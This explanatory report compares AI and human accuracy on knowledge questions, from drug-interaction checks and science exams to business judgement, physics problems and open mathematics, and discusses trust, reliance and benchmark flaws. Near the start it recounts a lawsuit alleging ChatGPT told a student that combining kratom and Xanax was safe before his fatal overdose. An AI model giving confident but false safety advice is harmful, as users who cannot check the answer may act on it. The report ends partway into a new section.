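# AI accuracy on knowledge questions and public trust in AI answers

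## What would it mean for AI to answer knowledge questions better than people?

A knowledge question is one that someone asks to find out what is true, from a single fact (when did the bridge open?) to an expert judgement (will it carry heavier trains?). People have long looked for answers from one another, in reference books and, more recently, through search engines. Many now ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each chatbot uses a language model, an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text and produces answers in ordinary language. How often those answers are right, compared with the answers people would have given, is a separate question from whether the people who believe them have good reason to.

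A 2026 lawsuit concerns both the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and a user's trust in them. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, used ChatGPT for information about drugs and died of an overdose in May 2025. According to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, his parents allege that the chatbot had advised him it was safe to combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. OpenAI replied that he had used a version since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the parents' lawyers attribute the death to kratom and Xanax together with alcohol. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Nelson's mother once asked him whether the chatbot was always reliable, and he swore that it had access to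 "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right".

These claims come from only one side, but the situation they describe is common. Anyone who asks about something they do not know gets a fluent reply and has little knowledge of their own to check it against.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Developers then train the model to answer questions, using good answers and problems with checkable results.

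The model does not look anything up in this process. Its parameters hold regularities from the training text, so Nelson's picture of a machine consulting the whole internet was wrong for any answer produced this way. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, a sceptical commentary, concludes from the same mechanism that the outputs are not reasoning in the human sense. That may be true, but it would still take testing to find out how often the outputs are right.

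*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. In September 2025, the researchers gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for major or contraindicated interactions only. The model had no drug database to consult. It produced 726 warnings. UpToDate, a reference tool that clinicians use, put only 80 of those in its two most serious categories and listed no interaction for 349. The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rates as major. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and the researchers treat UpToDate as a comparator, not as the truth, so some of the extra warnings may be sound. A reader who saw only the warnings could not have told which ones were. False statements that a model presents as fact are called hallucinations, and they read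 like true ones because the model generates both in the same way.

With retrieval, a system first looks up documents, often on the web, and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. How much this helps depends on what the documents contain. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three small models on indications (conditions a drug treats) and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take it). When the retrieved passage named the disease, accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on indications and 14.2 on contraindications. When the passage did not mention the disease, accuracy fell by 11.3 and 8.9 points. When it named only the family of diseases, the models often picked another disease in that family instead. Larger models may well do better, so the direction of these effects is more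 informative than their size.

Accuracy fell with passages that didn't answer the question because the models more often said they did not have enough information. That response counts as a failure on an exam, but it is better than a wrong guess for someone about to take two drugs together. To abstain well, a system needs some measure of its own uncertainty. Model calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are correct.

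Retrieval could also let users check answers if they can see the documents. Biswas and Lin (2026) point out in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that a search engine lists documents to compare, while a chatbot usually presents a finished synthesis. In 368,644 exchanges, mostly with ChatGPT and other chatbots between 2023 and 2025, they found that 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records do not always keep what the screen showed, so the share with links was probably higher, but the gap between the two figures is very wide.

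### Four kinds of knowledge question

Some knowledge questions ask for facts that anyone can look up, such as which class of drugs Xanax belongs to. Others need a specialist but still have an agreed answer. For example, two competent pharmacists given a list of eight medicines will mostly name the same dangerous pairs. Questions of judgement have no agreed answer. Good doctors may disagree, with reasons on both sides, about whether a patient in intensive care should stay on two drugs that interact because stopping either would be worse. Nobody has yet answered some other questions, such as how an unstudied combination of drugs affects the liver over twenty years.

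Look-up facts and agreed specialist questions are closed-ended, meaning that each has one agreed answer, which an examiner can mark right or wrong. Most test scores for AI come from questions like these. Questions of judgement have no such answer key, so testers need a substitute. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which collects human results on many AI tests, gives a human score of 79.6% on two tests of professional work in finance and law. That figure measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how often they were right. Open questions have no key of any sort. An answer needs a proof or an experiment that others can check, and doing "better than people" means making a discovery.

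In practice, factual errors can be hard to separate from differences in judgment. Of GPT-5's 726 drug warnings, 262 concerned pairs for which UpToDate recommends monitoring the patient, a grade below changing the treatment. Some of those 262 warnings are errors about pharmacology, but others may be disagreements about how much caution is enough.

### Better than whom?

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts the people into tiers. Average humans are crowd workers or other non-specialists, skilled generalists have an advanced education in some other field, and domain experts typically hold a PhD in the subject. Above single experts come committees, whose scores pool several people's answers, and a few top performers. The tier makes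 an enormous difference, as the human scores in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* show:

| Test | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Estimate for candidates at the 95th percentile | 89.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard multiple-choice science questions | PhD holders and students from other fields | 21.9% |
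| GPQA Diamond | PhD holders and students in the field | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | A human annotator | 94.4% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Teams totalling 40 people, pooled | 35% |

A model that scores 60% on MMLU is far better than the average adult and far worse than a strong candidate, and both statements are true at once. (The best models now score above every one of these human tiers on science questions.)

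The most relevant comparison for everyday use is probably with an adult who has a search engine. The SimpleQA questions are so obscure that a person could plausibly score 94.4% only by looking things up. The outsiders who took GPQA could also search the web, but they scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing, partly because the Diamond set consists of questions that most outsiders had got wrong. On a less strictly selected set, outsiders scored 43% in biology and 31% in chemistry, against 66.7% and 72% for specialists. A search engine therefore seems to close most of the gap when somebody has written the answer down, and much less of it when finding the answer takes training.

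Even the score for "a specialist" depends on which specialists were tested. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a second group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI, who scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond. A model at 75% would score higher than this group but lower than the experts in the table. The Lab attributed the estimated 89.8% on MMLU to domain experts in its first analysis and to top high-school students in its second. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the baseline for educated non-specialists comes from a single computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics. The Lab acknowledges that its scores for most human groups rest on two to four data points, from studies with different time limits, incentives and tools.

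AI has to score higher still to beat a group of people. On CSQA2, a test of common-sense questions, individuals averaged 90.3% and a majority vote reached 94.1%. But few people with a question can consult a group, so the fair comparison for them is with the source they would otherwise have used, such as a friend, a web page or a pharmacist. For a hospital deciding whether to replace its drug-interaction software, the fair comparison is with that software.

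### Which questions count as "most"?

A model that beats specialists on nine exam questions in ten may not beat them on most questions people ask, because examiners pick questions for their own purposes. GPQA's makers, for example, wanted questions that people outside the field would get wrong. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a test for which professionals wrote tasks and then made them harder over several rounds of revision, partly using language models. It is unclear how closely the revised tasks still resemble actual work. Selecting questions in these ways can understate a model's everyday accuracy as easily as overstate it, since most everyday questions are not written to be hard.

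Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It only inflates the model's score, much as seeing a leaked exam inflates a student's.

Real questions are also messier than test questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that tests strip out ambiguity, social context and judgement under uncertainty. A real question may also omit a fact that decides the answer. For example, someone who asks whether two drugs are safe to take together may not mention that they drink alcohol. Even when every statement in a reply is true, the reply can leave out an important warning. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* covers patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs. The statements in the replies were mostly true, with mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. Yet one of Copilot's 240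 answers and three of Gemini's 231 contained none of the relevant information in the fact sheets used as the answer key.

A claim that AI answers "most questions" better than people means little unless we know how the questions were counted, because there is more than one valid way to do it. Counting each distinct question once gives a rare specialist puzzle as much weight as a question that millions of people ask every day, while weighting questions by how often people ask them makes common facts and practical advice dominate.

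### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system's answers are likely to be right, and reliance is the behaviour of using or adopting them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone with a deadline, for example, may paste in an answer they only half believe. Records of behaviour are therefore poor evidence of what people believe. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of checkable answers in their next message. The other 71.3% includes both answers that users believed and answers they checked elsewhere.

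In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance means adopting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the advice with what the person would have concluded alone. On that view, someone who replaces their own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from an AI is no worse off.

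The case-by-case standard is stricter than it looks. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a user alone would get 60 right. If the user accepts every answer, they get 95 right, but the other five count as over-reliance. If they try to be critical but can't tell which answers are wrong, they might reject 20 at random and use their own instead. They can then expect about 88 right answers, seven fewer than if they had accepted everything, assuming their errors are unrelated to the system's.

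Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the actual accuracy of the answers. More trust is not better in itself, as Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, stress; what matters is whether it tracks the system's capability under the conditions the user meets. Crossing accuracy with trust gives four combinations:

| | High trust | Low trust |
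|---|---|---|
| **High accuracy** | The user mostly adopts right answers | Under-reliance: a doctor dismisses a correct diagnosis from the system |
| **Low accuracy** | Over-reliance: the user acts on false answers, as Nelson's parents allege he did | The user avoids the errors and gets little from the system |

The table simplifies by treating trust as if it decided behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) presents that link as a hypothesis to test, predicting that high trust would lead people to accept more wrong recommendations and low trust would lead them to reject more right ones.

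### Accurate, trusted and still unjustified

Two people can trust a chatbot's answers about drugs for very different reasons. One has compared fifty of the answers with a pharmacist's and found two mistakes. The other believes that a machine with access to everything on the internet has to be right. If the chatbot is accurate about drugs, both get good answers today. But the second person's reason would apply equally to a chatbot that was wrong half the time, so their trust will not fall when accuracy does, which could happen after an update or when the conversation moves to a subject the chatbot handles badly.

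*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The definition applies separately to each ability a user expects of the system, so trust may be warranted for look-up facts but not for judgements about risk. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set a similar condition in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They argue that people can depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia they cannot check, provided the source is reliable and "the trust itself needs to be suitably sensitive to this reliability". This condition is demanding for the models Anthropic itself sells.

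Most people learn most of what they know about medicine through deference, which means adopting an answer because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons themselves. A patient who defers to a doctor has some indirect evidence that the doctor is reliable, such as a licence, which the doctor can lose. A chatbot's user could also have indirect evidence, without verifying every answer, if independent testers had measured that model on that type of question and the user knew the result.

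The more direct evidence is ground-truth feedback, which means learning afterwards whether an answer was right. People get this within a day for weather forecasts, but mostly don't get it for drug questions. Someone who takes two medicines together because a chatbot said it was safe, and feels fine the next morning, cannot tell whether the answer was correct or the combination was risky but did no harm that time.

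## Do AI systems already score above human experts on knowledge questions?

Someone who cannot check a chatbot's answers can still judge it by comparing its test scores with those of people who took the same tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has collected such results and put models and people on a common scale. In its first analysis, which covered mainly technical and scientific tests, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. In its second analysis, from September 2026, the best models score above every group of people on scientific knowledge but still trail experts on abstract puzzles.

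### One scale or four?

A single scale works only if whoever does better on one test also tends to do better on the others, which isn't the case when the scale includes both people and models. Nearly everyone can solve VPCT, a set of simple visual puzzles, but hardly anyone outside the relevant field can answer GPQA's science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on VPCT.

The Lab therefore gave each test-taker, human or machine, four abilities instead of one. Each test draws on the four in different proportions and has its own difficulty. The expected score is

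g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the a's are the weights the test puts on them, d is the difficulty, g is the score from blind guessing and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On an exam with four options, g is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty is halfway up the curve and should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%.

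The Lab fitted all these numbers at once to the scores of models and people, then named each ability after the tests that depend on it most:

- Fluid Intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, where the solver works out a rule from a few examples.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons.
- Agentic Capabilities: long tasks such as fixing software, as opposed to answering questions.
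- Legacy QA: older question-and-answer tests that models had mostly mastered by 2024.

The calculation divides people into nine tiers: the Lab's three main groups, a committee of each, individual top performers, and two levels of high-school competitors.

On the science axis, the Lab gives a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 that the best models have passed each of the nine. In the Lab's underlying data, the best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and domain experts scored 81.2%. The gap was wider on WMDP, at 87.5% against 60.5% in biology and 80.9% against 43.3% in chemistry. On the puzzle axis, the best models are roughly level with skilled generalists. If the recent trend continues, they will reach the level of domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028.

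### How far to trust the index

Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. With so few scores, many different sets of abilities fit the data equally well. The Lab's repeated runs produced different sets of four axes until it added two assumptions. One was that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The other was that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee at least as good as its members.

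Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. The difference is large for agentic tasks, where the tiers moved by an average of 2.71 units on the Lab's scale. On the science axis they moved by only 0.04, so models still lead there. The result changes on the puzzle axis, where the best models fall below even the average human in those four runs.

The claim that experts lead on puzzles also rests on a reasonable assumption rather than on measured scores. The Lab's data contain no domain expert's score on ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three tests that define the axis. Experts rank high there because the Lab assumed they are at least as good as skilled generalists, whose 98% on ARC-AGI comes from science and engineering graduates.

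The science axis places every model since 2023 above all the human tiers, yet UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page of test runs from December 2025, lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, well below the experts' 81.2%. That run took two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. The axis and the GPT-5.1 score probably disagree because the axis pools GPQA with tests like WMDP, on which even chemists with PhDs did badly. The Lab itself thinks the axis measures breadth of recall across a field more than the ability to do science. The direct scores are better evidence than the axis of whether models outscore human experts.

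### Which experts did the models beat?

Direct scores can also mislead, because the size of the AI lead depends on which score is used for human experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and PhD experts at 65%, a lead of 31 points. With the Lab's figure for experts, the lead is 15 points.

Both human figures come from GPQA's creators, but they cover different sets of questions. The 65% is the experts' average on a larger collection. The Diamond set is 198 questions selected from it after experts and outsiders had tried them. Broadly, a question was included if the experts who checked it agreed with its answer, in some cases only after seeing their mistake, and if most outsiders got it wrong. Leaving out questions that experts had got wrong raised their average to 81%. Artificial Analysis therefore compares a model's score on the Diamond set with the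 experts' score on the larger collection.

The 81% figure overstates the experts' accuracy, because questions were kept partly on the basis of whether those same experts had answered them correctly. The experts OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so their 69.7% is probably closer to what a specialist would score on seeing the Diamond set for the first time.

Sources often mix up these figures. The government page attributes the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper. LabIndex, a site that tracks test results, lists experts at 65% but puts models scoring 94.3% ahead by 24 points, a gap that fits the 69.7% figure instead.

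The best models score above all three baselines. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most matched closely, so the lead doesn't seem to come from developers exaggerating. GPQA can measure little further improvement. LabIndex reports an estimate that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the practical ceiling at around 95%, and GPT-6 Astra already scores slightly above that. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the company has stopped running the test on new models.

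### An exam without a human score

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be harder. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Maths makes up 41% of the exam.

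The organisers first tested every proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and these went on to human reviewers. The models' low scores are therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected, as the organisers acknowledge. GPT-4o got 2.7%. GPT-5, the best model in the published results, got 25.3%, but it is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

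The organisers write of a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but their results table lists only models. No group of people appears to have sat the whole exam, presumably because the questions span more than a hundred subjects. Someone who can translate Palmyrene is unlikely to know hummingbird anatomy. Each of the thousand specialists who wrote the questions could answer their own, but would probably score very low on the full 2,500.

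A fairer way to measure human performance would be to give each question to a second specialist in the same field who had not seen the answer, though this would be expensive. Without that baseline, the exam scores can be used to compare models with each other but not with people.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

MMLU's questions and answers have been online for years, so they may have been in a model's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs of this in three ways.

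First they took 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and searched the web for each. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The figure measures how easy the questions are to find online, not whether a model trained on them. The two researchers also estimated that contamination raised scores by about four percentage points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing scores on contaminated and clean questions.

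The researchers then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions in two ways, once as a plain paraphrase and once describing the key person or thing indirectly instead of naming it. If a model knows the subject, the wording should make little difference. Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered all three versions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. Their average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original wording to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

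There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. An indirect description adds a step, because the reader has to work out who or what it refers to. People might lose points on it too, but none were tested on the reworded questions. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely more than guessing would give. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so such a low score from a strong model suggests a fault in how the researchers collected its answers. The 14.6-point drops for both Llama and Qwen on the indirect versions are harder to dismiss.

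In the third test, the researchers hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. They concluded that 72.5% of questions triggered signs of memorisation. Much of that came from filling in a single missing word, which a good reader can often do from context. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is better evidence that they had seen the questions.

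Contamination could plausibly account for the models' lead over people on MMLU, but probably not on GPQA. Losing seven points on MMLU would take a model from just over 90% to below the 89.8% that the test's makers estimated for strong candidates. The same loss on GPQA Diamond would leave the best models at about 89%, still comfortably above the specialists.

### Pop songs and film props

Unlike pub quizzes, academic tests cover subjects that textbooks and encyclopedias also cover well. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French, on 288 topics, from a quiz website. The models did best on subjects such as history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on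 the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a market trader.

Five French speakers then answered the questions on the six topics where the models had done best and the six where they had done worst. The models beat the people on the first six and lost to them on the other six. Part of this result was inevitable because the topics were chosen based on the models' own scores.

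On the models' worst topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner questions to expert ones, while the models stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing at every level. Someone who has never followed a singer's career can usually still name the big hit, but the models could not reliably answer equally basic questions on these topics. A user would therefore be wrong to assume that these models will answer a question correctly just because it is simple.

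This result may not apply to the chatbots most people use. The 30 models were all small or medium-sized ones that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 (released in 2024), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. None was a commercial model, and none could search the web in the main test. In a side experiment, two did better when they could search the web. Five people are also too few for a firm conclusion, and Mosolova and Seddah call that part of their study a pilot.

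The trivia results show how much a score depends on who picks the questions. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) see this as a flaw in question-based tests generally, since such tests can measure only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. They instead take 10,000 random subjects from Wikipedia and ask models for all the information they have about each. They then check how many of a model's statements are supported by Wikipedia or other web pages, and how much of the information in those sources the model left out. They tested 20 models this way in September and October 2026, and the commercial ones did best. A human baseline would be hard to find. Most people could say almost nothing about a random Wikipedia subject, so the models would surely cover more, whatever their errors.

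### Questions of professional judgement

In the studies so far, every question had one agreed answer. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company Sovrano AI, tested models on business decisions, which have no single agreed answer. For the test, 47 experienced professionals wrote 413 questions based on real European cases in finance, marketing, business and product development. A question might involve, for example, planning redundancies in Germany, where the works council has to be consulted. The author of each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

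Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had produced it, checking it against the checklist and rating it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the ratings. For 33 of the questions, the author also wrote an ideal answer, which two other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers.

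| Who answered | Questions | Solved | Checklist met | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33 | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 413 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 413 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 413 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 413 | 26.9% | 47.5% | 3.64 |
| GLM-5.2 | 413 | 21.1% | 42.9% | 3.41 |
| Mistral Large | 413 | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 |

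Most of the large gap in the "solved" column comes from the checklists, which the human experts had written themselves. A person who has listed the seven things a good answer must contain will naturally include them in their own. On the general ratings, where that advantage is smaller, Claude Fable 5 was only 0.19 points behind the experts.

The way questions were selected also made the test harder for the models. Question writers had to rewrite each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which was also the pass mark for the real test. The models had no web search, documents or other tools, which an executive would normally have.

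Even so, graders who did not know who had written each answer put the human one first in 74% of the direct rankings, which don't depend on the checklist score. People with first-hand experience of a case still seem to give better advice on it than the models tested. Two of those models' makers have since released newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may already be smaller. It is also unclear how a typical consultant who had not lived through the case would have done.

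*Xpertbench* (2026), from the ByteDance Seed research team, has a similar purpose and covers 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and education. The best model scored about 66%. The team calls the shortfall from 100% an "expert-gap", but it would measure the gap between models and experts only if experts scored 100%. The team selected tasks that were hard for models, and experts writing a checklist do not always agree on what belongs on it. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% on the finance tasks and 42.84% on the science and engineering tasks, so a single average is a poor measure of professional judgement.

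### When the answer key is wrong

A test score measures agreement with an answer key written by people. Errors in the key were a minor problem while models knew much less than the people writing the tests, but they become serious once models are good enough to be right when the key is wrong.

The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using its own AI agent and independent specialists. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

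Ríos blames the way the organisers selected questions. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 proposed questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that models can answer 80% of the other 95. The organisers reject the 76 questions that the models get right and keep the 19 sound ones that the models get wrong. They also keep nearly all of the 5 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer to one of those is marked wrong. About a fifth of the 24 remaining questions are then faulty, and that share rises as the models used for filtering improve. Human reviewers are supposed to catch the faulty questions afterwards, but The Decoder notes that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

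In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the exam with specialists, using models as a cross-check. They confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as written and repaired others. Seven models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that had contained an error. Errors in the original exam had therefore caused many correct answers to be marked wrong.

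FrontierMath had the same trouble, even though mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed. Together these made up 42% of the total, about eight times the estimated rate. Wrong answer keys lower human scores too, so the errors don't automatically favour the models, but they do mean that small differences between scores on the old version meant very little.

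### Physics problems that caught out their authors

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of models correcting experts. It contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that nobody could plausibly guess. Most extend a known calculation to a new case. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the study of information in black holes, in a space with one dimension fewer than in a published paper. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the original calculation, and a physicist from another area would need much longer.

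The researchers tested five AI agents, meaning language models with tools for running code and, in one version of the test, searching the web. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both versions. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. No agent took either version more than once, so a difference of one or two problems isn't meaningful.

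GPT-6 Astra's score was initially lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. The corrected solutions all matched the model's answers. The only problem it failed was one that no agent solved. That problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it requires reading the question's wording slightly loosely.

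No group of physicists took the test, so there is no human score. The physicists who wrote the problems had, in effect, answered them, and several made errors in their own specialities, while GPT-6 Astra missed one problem in total. It would be unfair to treat this as an exam result, because the physicists were writing problems, not competing. The researchers also looked for errors mainly where the model disagreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any wrong answer that the model and the key shared. Because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, this would require the model and the physicist to make the same mistake.

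Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The evidence is good, and contamination is a smaller worry than with MMLU, although a few contributors had used AI while working on their problems and the researchers can't rule out a leak. They don't extend the conclusion to physics as a whole. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has decided which question is worth asking, and in their experience current agents are poor at judging which questions are.

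### Questions nobody had answered

When AI solves an open problem in mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, so there is no need to rely on a human-written answer key that may contain errors. This makes the AI proofs of 2026 unusually solid evidence. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about points in the plane. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. In some of the cases that Chandra and colleagues cite, the people prompting the AI had no formal mathematical training.

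On each of those questions, the AI did something no mathematician had managed. But a list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up this complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao, who also pointed out that the cost of the attempts and the amount of human guidance are often not disclosed.

To get a proper success rate, Bloom chose 68 conjectures in advance, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting among the 652 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time and no human help. They had to write any proof in Lean, a proof assistant. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models settled none. These results could understate what the models can do,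 because a model may have found a correct argument but been unable to write it in Lean.

The 3% score can't be fairly compared with human performance. The list included only conjectures that nobody had settled, so mathematicians had scored zero on it by construction. That makes two solutions for a few hundred dollars each remarkable, but it also makes the comparison unfair to mathematicians, just as keeping only the questions that models fail would be unfair to models. In a fair comparison, mathematicians and models would start on the same new problems at the same time.

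Forecasting questions, such as whether a government will fall by March, avoid the problems of contamination and faulty answer keys because nobody knows the answer when the question is asked, and events eventually show who was right. However, if a question takes a year to resolve, the models that answered it are out of date before anyone can score them, and a published comparison with expert forecasters describes systems that few people still use. It is therefore unsettled whether current models forecast better than experts.

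The table below compares, for each kind of question, how well people and the best models tested do. It doesn't cover the weaker systems that people may encounter in practice, for example in Google's AI Overviews.

| Kind of question | Human comparison | Who leads | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist science with one agreed answer (GPQA Diamond) | PhD-level experts, 69.7% or 81.2% | Models, at up to 96.3% | Strong: the lead survives any choice of expert score |
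| General exam questions (MMLU) | Estimate for strong candidates, 89.8% | Models, narrowly | Moderate to weak: the questions are public and the human figure is an estimate |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | None for the whole exam | Unknown | None, and many answers in the original key are wrong |
| Popular-culture trivia | Five French speakers | People, on the topics models know least | Weak: no commercial models took part |
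| Abstract puzzles | Average people and graduates, but no experts | Graduates and probably experts, narrowly | Moderate for graduates, weak for experts |
| Business judgement (EuroExec) | Question authors, on 33 of 413 questions | People | Moderate to weak: the authors also wrote the checklists |
| Research calculations in physics | Solutions by the specialists who set the problems | Models, probably | Moderate: no human group sat the test |
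| Open problems in mathematics | All earlier attempts by mathematicians | Models on the problems they solved, unknown overall | Strong for each checked proof, weak for a general comparison |
| Forecasts of future events | Expert forecasters | Unsettled | Weak: results arrive after the models are out of date |

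## How often are AI answers wrong, and do the systems show when they are unsure?

Most exams score "I don't know" no higher than a false answer, although only the false answer is dangerous for a user who cannot check it. AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts the two separately.

### What a model knows without looking anything up

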